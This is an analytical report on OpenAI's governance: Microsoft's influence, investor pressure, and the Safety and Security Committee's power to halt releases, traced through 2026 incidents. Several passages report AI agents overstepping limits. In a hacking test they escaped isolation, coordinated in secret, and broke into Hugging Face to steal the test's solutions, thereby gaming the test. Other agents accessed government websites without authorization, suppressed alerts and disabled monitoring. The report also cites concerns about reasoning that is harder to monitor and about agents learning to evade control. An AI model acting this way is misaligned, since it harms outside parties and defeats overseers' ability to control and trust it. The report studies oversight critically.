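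The CMA examined money, computing power and the licence:

- As the largest funder, Microsoft had exerted "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy despite having few formal rights. New investors and bank credit in 2024 made OpenAI less dependent on its money.
- Control over computing power let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. This too had lessened since January 2025, when Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could obtain more capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training.
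- The licence and related contract terms affected OpenAI's dealings with other companies. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The published text does not explain why. An agreement with Apple did go ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that Microsoft was not the only source of pressure. It did not consider Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors decisive.

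In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, because OpenAI had found investors, suppliers and partners in ways that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA relied heavily on changes made to the partnership in January 2025, only weeks earlier. It therefore left open whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI before then, when OpenAI could get computing power only through Microsoft.

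Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the outcome a sign that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the CMA. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* noted that the decision came one day after the inquiry formally launched. The CMA had already been gathering evidence for 15 months, which makes the timing less suspicious. But the published text omits much of the evidence on how Microsoft used its power, so the CMA's reasoning is hard for outsiders to check.

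The decision is only indirect evidence about safety, because the CMA studied commercial policy. The published version describes no case in which Microsoft demanded or blocked a model's release. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products. An investor that can influence a partnership with a competitor could probably also press for an earlier launch, but the CMA did not establish that Microsoft had done so.

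### Whether Microsoft has less influence now

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts the April 2026 amendment as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. Over that period, Microsoft lost its exclusive position as supplier of computing power, then its right of first refusal over new capacity, and finally its exclusive licence. Microsoft would now find it much harder than in 2023 to punish an unwelcome decision by withholding computing power. If OpenAI's committee delayed a model today, Microsoft could still complain as a major shareholder, but OpenAI would have other places to train and sell its models.

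OpenAI had some of this freedom before April because it already had agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds, as Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. But Microsoft was still its primary cloud partner, and OpenAI had promised in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The rule that products normally appear on Azure first could also make it harder to try a new model cautiously on another cloud.

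The amendment did much less to limit what Microsoft can release. Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive, so OpenAI can offer the same rights to others, but Microsoft can still use the models through 2032, two years beyond the term of the 2023 contract. OpenAI's directors can therefore better resist pressure over their own launches, but they are probably no better able to prevent a launch by Microsoft. They may even be less able to do so than in 2023, because they can no longer keep AGI from Microsoft by declaring on their own that OpenAI has reached it. More companies could gain such rights if OpenAI licenses its models to them. A cloud provider that only hosts a model for OpenAI is less of a problem, since OpenAI can decline to supply it.

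OpenAI now relies partly on other large financiers instead of Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. SoftBank was also among the first funders of Stargate, a venture announced in January 2025 that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on computing infrastructure for OpenAI. The 2026 amendment cleared the way for Amazon to invest $50 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Ties Up Loose Ends as Wall Street Awaits IPO*. This would be almost four times the $13 billion Microsoft put in.

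There is little public evidence that these investors gained formal power over OpenAI. The CMA does not describe board seats or vetoes for SoftBank or Nvidia, and The Daily Upside does not mention any for Amazon. SoftBank did have leverage over the 2025 restructuring, because it had made part of its funding conditional on the restructuring. Amazon and Nvidia could have influence without special rights, since Amazon sells cloud computing and Nvidia makes the chips that most developers rely on.

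Having several financiers makes it less likely that any one of them can dictate to the board. OpenAI could more easily survive a dispute with Amazon if Microsoft and SoftBank kept supplying money and computing power. But these companies mostly want profitable models released without delay, so a committee that holds one back may have to disappoint all of them.

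## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of four directors, may have to decide whether to hold back a model and disappoint these companies. Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory group that included Sam Altman. It can now halt a release, and OpenAI has promised to notify the attorneys general of California and Delaware before weakening that power.

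### From advice to delaying a release

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2024). The committee had four directors, including Altman, and five employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members worked for the company whose safeguards they had to review. The committee had no power to block company decisions and had 90 days to send recommendations to the full board.

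The board changed the committee's membership in September 2024. Altman and the employees left, and Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI later declined to explain why Altman left the committee, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

The new committee also gained authority over launches. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it would have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns, but OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This left unclear whether the committee's four directors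 could delay a model if the rest of the board disagreed. The board set out the committee's powers in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

### The investors' conditions and the attorneys general's demands

Within weeks, OpenAI's investors had a financial means of pressing for changes to the structure that the committee belonged to. Journalists reported at the time that those who invested in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank's funding came with an earlier deadline, the end of 2025. Neither condition is known to have mentioned the committee. The investors had an obvious reason unrelated to the committee to want the change, because the old structure capped their profits and reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit.

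OpenAI published a plan in December 2024 that would have satisfied its investors. A new public benefit corporation would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers, policy advocates and a former OpenAI employee, points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any minority shareholder. A committee of the nonprofit's board would therefore have had no authority over the company's models.

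The attorneys general of Delaware and California could obstruct OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to examine the deal. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices.

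This is the officials' own account of their success, and Musk's lawsuit and an open letter organised by critics also put pressure on OpenAI. But OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, and it accepted twenty of their conditions, so the officials very probably did change the outcome. The investors' deadline may even have helped them, because OpenAI stood to lose billions if the review ran past December 2025, which gave it a reason to concede points in October.

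The investors still got much of what they wanted. The restructuring removed the profit cap, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Before 2025 the nonprofit managed the entire business and could put its mission above profit in any decision. It can now do so only on safety and security matters, though it also has the right to choose the company's directors.

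### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed contract with the Foundation. Delaware's statement of no objection contains nearly the same commitments. The main ones are these:

| Point | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Where the committee sits | On the Foundation's board. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security |
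| Halting a release | The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
| What the company's directors may weigh on safety | Only the mission, and no financial interest of shareholders |
| The chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. May attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get |
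| The company's directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can also remove them |
| Directors who serve only the Foundation | At least two within a year, including the chair |
| Notice to California | 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission or in its own right to appoint directors; "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority |
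| Enforcement | The San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes with California, and neither side can end the memorandum alone |

In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. They also protect those powers by requiring the board to warn the attorneys general before changing them. In September 2024, the board could have taken back the committee's authority at its next meeting without telling anyone.

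The clause about risk thresholds lets the committee refuse a release even if managers have followed OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities exactly. That policy defines how dangerous a model's capabilities must be before certain safeguards become compulsory. It also allows OpenAI, under some conditions, to relax its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without them. The committee can halt releases, but the memorandum does not make clear whether it can also stop the training of a model. The committee's power does not cover Microsoft, which is not one of the "controlled affiliates" it oversees.

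When OpenAI's directors decide about safety, they may not consider investors' losses at all, which is a stronger rule than the usual balancing duty at a public benefit corporation. An investor who sued over a delayed model would therefore have a weak case. But the rule is easier to evade than it looks, because OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety and security issue, and its mission of benefiting humanity is broad. A director could argue that humanity would be worse off if a delay made OpenAI lose its lead or its funding, and so reach the decision investors prefer without mentioning their financial interests.

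Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although shareholders acting without the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26 percent cannot block a removal alone, but about nine in ten of the other owners' votes would have to support it. If Microsoft, which holds roughly 27 percent, also opposed the removal, the vote would fall well short. Even if investors did dismiss a cautious director, they could not choose a more compliant one, because the Foundation would appoint the replacement.

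Other clauses leave more room for the Foundation's own board to weaken the committee:

- The promise of notice covers changes to the committee's authority but not to its membership. The memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring, so the board could replace him with any other director who serves only the Foundation.
- The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The 21 days' notice would give California time to go to court, but no automatic veto.
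- California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review major transactions, but not to check whether the committee was right to approve a model.

The attorneys general would also struggle to detect a violation. OpenAI's senior managers must meet California's officials every quarter, and the company must publish a yearly report on progress towards its mission, but neither duty explicitly requires it to disclose which releases the committee questioned or approved. The memorandum sets no fines. If OpenAI broke it, Bonta would have to find out what happened in the committee's confidential proceedings and then persuade a judge. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle also sue the Foundation's directors for letting a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons, but they would have to prove that motive.

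### Who can overrule whom

A warning from OpenAI's safety staff passes through several people before it reaches the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains the risk thresholds, describes the route for models that might cause severe harm:

1. Staff test the model and write reports on its dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend the release, ask for more tests or propose stronger protections.
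3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any risk that remains.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports from management.
5. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The chief executive has considerable power over the early steps. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework does not have the ability to "filibuster". A cautious adviser can therefore record an objection but cannot stop Altman, and may not be reappointed.

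It therefore matters what reaches the committee and whether a release has to wait for it. The framework allows the committee to review decisions but does not require its approval for a release, and it gives the board the power to reverse decisions. The memorandum, signed six months later, gives the committee a right of approval and allows it to halt a release itself. The memorandum should prevail because it is a binding agreement and the framework is a company policy, but employees who follow the framework as written could launch a model before the committee has considered it.

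OpenAI has been slow to remove the conflict. It announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that the framework still dated from April 2025 and did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, refers to the same rules on deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, still describes safety decisions that "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and "overseen" by the committee, which is much weaker than a right of approval. The wording may just be careless. The contract that defines the right would show whether the company must wait for the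 committee, but OpenAI has not published it.

The committee has also lost some authority over OpenAI's safety framework, at least on paper. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve the framework. Under the 2025 version, changes go from the advisory group to the chief executive like any other decision, and the committee's approval is not required.

It is less clear whether the Foundation's full board can overrule the committee. The published documents do not provide for an appeal when the committee halts a model. But the other directors could probably overturn a halt by changing the committee's authority, which requires notifying the attorneys general first, or by replacing its members, which requires no notice. Either step would be deliberate and leave a record, which might deter them in a dispute over a few weeks' delay but perhaps not over a model worth billions.

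The committee also depends on how many people work on safety questions before they reach it and how many work for its directors. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. The committee's members are part-time, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about this. The Foundation's directors can therefore get the committee more staff if it lacks them.

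### Nine directors on both boards

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published in October 2026, counts eleven directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

Kolter and Christiano are two of eleven directors, and a majority is six. To remove someone from the company's board or stop a change in the committee's powers, they would need the votes of four of the nine directors who sit on both boards. O'Brien reported that in November 2025 the committee's three members other than Kolter all sat on both boards. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter needs two of them to halt a release.

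Critics object that these directors cannot police themselves. As members of the company's board, they might approve a budget that depends on income from a new model, and then have to judge for the Foundation whether that model is safe enough to sell. Not For Private Gain argues that if they are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors is "effectively meaningless". Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further and told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit's board did try to do so in November 2023, but it failed, so the episode does little to refute him.

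Some directors also have financial ties to companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, lead companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. None of the four is an OpenAI employee, and the memorandum lets the company's board decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

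Even a director who served only the Foundation would have some financial motive. The Foundation is one of the company's largest shareholders, and it will receive additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. A tenfold rise from the 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the share award rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The money would go to charity, so directors would not gain personally, but they may find it easier to justify a risky launch to help cure diseases than to benefit investors.

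OpenAI's public replies have been general. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the company did not answer when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would safeguard the Foundation's independence. Responding to an earlier petition from critics, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations", which does not address the overlap.

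The agreements provide a better defence of having directors sit on both boards. On safety, directors must consider only the mission whichever board they are sitting on, so a shared director has the same legal duty on both. Directors on both boards must also take yearly training in these duties, though the company's own chief compliance officer helps to give it. Shared directors also know the business and, because they sit on the company's board, should hear about major launches in time to object. In 2022, two outside directors found out about ChatGPT from social media.

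This defence is more convincing about directors' information than about their motives. The legal duty helps only if directors recognise that a question concerns safety and set aside what they know about the company's finances, and outsiders can hardly check whether they do either. The agreements would offer more assurance if they required most of the committee's members, not only its chair, to stay off the company's board.

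The overlap matters much less in a dispute with investors than in one with management, because Microsoft and SoftBank cannot elect directors either way. Not For Private Gain suggests that if most directors are loyal to the company, the Foundation's special shares will mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit while fighting off a takeover bid from Musk. Shares that protect a cautious committee from investors could therefore also protect Altman and a board that wanted to release a model quickly.

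## OpenAI's committee during the incidents and releases of 2026

In November 2025 Zico Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether his committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because the committee's proceedings are confidential, O'Brien reported. On 12 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, reports that Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

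Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has changed OpenAI's decisions. He was under oath and could be prosecuted for lying, and a committee has little reason to request a delay unless managers plan to launch sooner. But the quoted passages do not show which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what was wrong with them. The testimony also suited OpenAI, a defendant in the case.

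The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may not argue because they fully accept the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for short, inexpensive delays. Outsiders would learn more from a dispute over an expensive delay, and there were several occasions for one in the second half of 2026.

When OpenAI announces that it is holding a model back, the committee may have blocked a release that managers wanted. Managers may also have decided to wait and asked the committee to endorse the decision, or decided alone and told the committee afterwards. An announcement in the company's name is consistent with all three, but only the first would show that the committee can bind the company.

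### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026), which disclosed its role on 21 July, reported that the agents were taking a test of hacking ability without their usual safeguards. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then, according to the company's preliminary account, stole the test's solutions from Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

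OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted them to suspicious activity, which they traced to an improvised message board that the agents were using to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber tests three days later, shortly before the attack.

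It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. A part-time committee cannot make every decision that on-call staff face at short notice, but it could insist on rules about when a test must stop. It has this power because the agreements with the attorneys general let it oversee safety practices during model development as well as release. If it insisted on such rules before July, either they were too weak or staff did not follow them.

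The committee's strongest power, to halt a release, would not have helped. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Directors who review models shortly before launch might never have heard of the prototype. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers models used only internally, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which can expose the company to penalties under California law, applies largely to models deployed externally.

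The committee's role after the breach is better documented. OpenAI wrote that it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from" the committee and regularly briefing it on new controls that slowed research. It also promised to discuss the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. This wording suggests managers chose the controls and informed the committee. The committee may have asked for stricter ones, but OpenAI did not say so.

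### The pauses and the two Astra models

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, and that it was pausing some work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* described the slowdown as one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model's development over security. Altman said OpenAI now wanted more convincing evidence that models stay aligned with human goals throughout training, according to *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*, from the Ukrainian news site Fraza.

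On 18 August OpenAI announced further steps to slow its training and promised new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. At the start of September it rated Astra Critical for cyber capabilities and began a limited release. Only a small group of testers was to get the model's full hacking abilities.

The Astra release was probably the committee's hardest decision of the year. Not For Private Gain explains that, under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a model once it reaches the Critical level, and was supposed to work out suitable safeguards before any model did. OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having updated the framework. It planned to rely on measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and additional monitoring, which Not For Private Gain called improvised. These measures may still be good, but OpenAI had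 not set a standard in advance that the committee could compare them with.

If the committee's right of approval works as the agreements describe, its members approved Astra's release or at least let it go ahead. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say over releases, including Astra's. The article also reports that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI did not answer questions about his position. The committee may have demanded the limits on access, or managers may have proposed them to get the model approved.

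In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. It then held back its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR calls the decision a delay, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI has chosen not to release the model, so it is unclear whether it will ever be released.

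When researchers raise concerns and a manager announces the decision, it looks more like a management decision than a committee veto. OpenAI may have dropped the model before the committee had to review it. Managers may also have expected the committee to reject the model, in which case the committee influenced the outcome without acting.

| 2026 | What happened | Who announced it | Who is documented as deciding | What the committee is known to have done |
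|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 21 July | A cyber test continues despite a warning, and agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI then disclosed its part | On-call staff let the test continue | Oversaw the later review and received briefings; earlier role unknown |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | OpenAI and Altman | The company; individuals unclear | Unclear |
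| 18 to 28 August | OpenAI slows training, then restarts its largest run | OpenAI | The company; individuals unclear | Unclear |
| Early September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and begins a limited release | OpenAI | The company; individuals unclear | Had a right of approval; how it used it is unclear |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models | OpenAI | The company; individuals unclear | Unclear |
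| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain for OpenAI | The company, after researchers raised concerns | Unclear |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety employees | OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October | The company; individuals unclear | Received a letter from them; reply unclear |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI over the July breach | Attorney General Rob Bonta | Bonta | Not applicable |

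None of these entries is a documented veto. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had used its power to delay releases or require safeguards.

### Investors, revenue and the planned listing

Not For Private Gain's September review mentions no investor pressing for or against the August pause or the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and NPR attributes the decision on Astra to researchers. This is weak evidence that investors stayed out, because an investor who complained about a pause in 2026 would probably have done so in private. The details of Nadella's part in choosing OpenAI's directors in November 2023, for example, became widely known through a trial more than two years later.

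OpenAI had a lot to lose from a slowdown. *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reported that investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026 and that it filed confidentially in June to list its shares on a stock exchange. Buyers of those shares would be paying mostly for future growth. OpenAI still accepted interruptions to training in August and September and slower research after the breach, and it gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference.

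Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI less than the timing suggests, because customers still had other new models to buy. OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI's losses from the training pauses are harder to estimate because they depend on how much later its next models arrive.

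Investors may also have wanted these pauses. A second breach shortly before the listing could have cost them far more than a few weeks' delay, and regulators and politicians were already watching. The pauses are therefore poor evidence that anyone at OpenAI overcame resistance from investors. It would be stronger evidence if the committee held back a profitable model when there was no recent breach, upcoming listing or close political scrutiny.

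The listing could also affect the committee. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power to choose directors and the committee's contractual rights will continue after the listing. Investors could ask the board to weaken the committee's authority as a condition of buying shares, but the board could not do so quietly because it would have to notify California first.

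### Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. In the foundation's announcement, Bret Taylor said Christiano's experience would strengthen the committee's work.

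Christiano (2026) was much less reassuring in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He reasons that AI systems may soon do AI research without people, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Developers also train today's agents to earn as much reward as they can, which may teach them to evade human control and hide what they did. He argues that very fast growth in capabilities would make this problem harder to solve and a failure more dangerous.

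He wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that he joined because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He did not want his joining to be taken as endorsing or criticizing OpenAI's safety practices, and said outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee itself does badly by this standard, since its deliberations are confidential and outsiders learned of its two formal requests only because of a lawsuit.

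Christiano may make it easier for the committee to refuse a release. If its four earlier members all stayed, it now has five, so he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority, whereas Kolter alone needed two. Christiano can also question a technical report in detail because he knows how dangerous models should be tested. He has said publicly that the danger is close, which would make it awkward for him to approve a release on weak evidence.

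Critics pointed out that Christiano's appointment came amid an uproar over safety and only about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who serves only the Foundation. The appointment may have both brought good publicity and improved the committee. Christiano joined shortly before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company had already begun to pause work in August without him, so the timing is little evidence that he caused the later decisions.

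### The dismissed employees' letter

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. On 8 October, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They warned that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules were.

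OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The three dispute this:

- They denied leaking information for a news article about new model designs that are harder to monitor.
- Korbak and Balesni said they had dealt with outside organisations as part of their jobs, and that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives.
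- Wang said she had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a written policy while doing what colleagues regard as normal. According to the letter, policies were "being developed in real time" during the investigation of the breach, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of them as clear. But the three have an obvious interest in their version, and OpenAI could hardly publish the sensitive material to prove its own. It is unclear whether the committee replied to the three.

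The dismissals are directly relevant to the committee's work. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had said that the committee was overseeing the company's own review of the breach. Directors who wanted to check the company's account of the incident would have had good reason to talk to him.

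He had also studied why "Astra-class" models had become harder to monitor through their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In September Not For Private Gain had repeated a rumour that OpenAI accepted harder monitoring in return for a smarter and cheaper model. The letter confirms that monitoring had become harder, but not that OpenAI chose the trade-off. A director would struggle to discover such a problem alone, because it appears in technical measurements that only a few employees make and understand.

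Warnings can fail to reach the committee for different reasons. On 27 June staff saw the suspicious activity but misjudged how serious it was, and freedom to speak would not have helped them. An employee may also recognise a danger but keep quiet for fear of losing their job. The dismissals make this more likely even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because the remaining staff cannot tell what could get them dismissed. OpenAI's anonymous hotline lets employees bypass their managers, but if only three people ran an unusual test, a report about it could identify its author. A written explanation of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as requested in the letter, would be more useful here.

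OpenAI's decision in July to split up its preparedness team may have had a similar effect. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents a reasonable case for the split: a company can file away a central risk team's warnings without acting on them, and analysts may learn more if they sit beside the engineers. But the analysts may then depend on managers who want to finish the model. The committee would get better-informed warnings, though perhaps fewer.

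### The critics' report card and California's lawsuit

A year after the agreements with the attorneys general, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*. They are probably the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, because they mention their own May 2026 letter to Bonta, and the Economic Security Project published an appeal to him from that coalition before OpenAI's planned listing. The appeal asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance provides independent oversight.

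The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years. Overall, it judges that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit, and that a year of the company's behaviour has proven this.

The report card makes a good case that most directors have conflicting duties and that safety staff have lost influence, but "proven" is too strong because neither point establishes what the committee decided about any model. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays also counts against the claim. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, reached a more mixed result in its point-by-point assessment. Based on Kolter's testimony, it rated OpenAI compliant with the promise that the committee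 can halt releases. It rated the company only "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, because of the breach and other incidents.

California Attorney General Bonta went further than either group, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November for developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he blamed the breach on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint also mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October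 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published since the breach.

No court has ruled on these allegations. But Bonta's office had been investigating the breach since at least early September, and OpenAI says it shared information with the office, so he probably knows more than most of the company's critics. The claims described in press accounts rest on laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, not on the memorandum that protects the committee. A judge could therefore find OpenAI's testing reckless without deciding whether the committee did its job. Still, the suit could make public documents about what the directors knew in June, as Musk's suit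 did with Kolter's testimony.

### Whether the committee bound OpenAI

The best argument that the committee influenced OpenAI's decisions starts with the two formal requests. Kolter described them under oath, and they concerned releases, where the committee's authority is clearest. OpenAI's later conduct is also consistent with managers taking the committee seriously, since they slowed training after a worrying assessment, limited access to Astra and withheld its successor. Showing that the committee caused this would require the launch dates before and after each request and evidence that managers had wanted the earlier date. For the decisions since July, it would require records showing that the committee asked for a pause or safeguard before managers had settled on it, or that managers changed a plan because they expected the committee to refuse.

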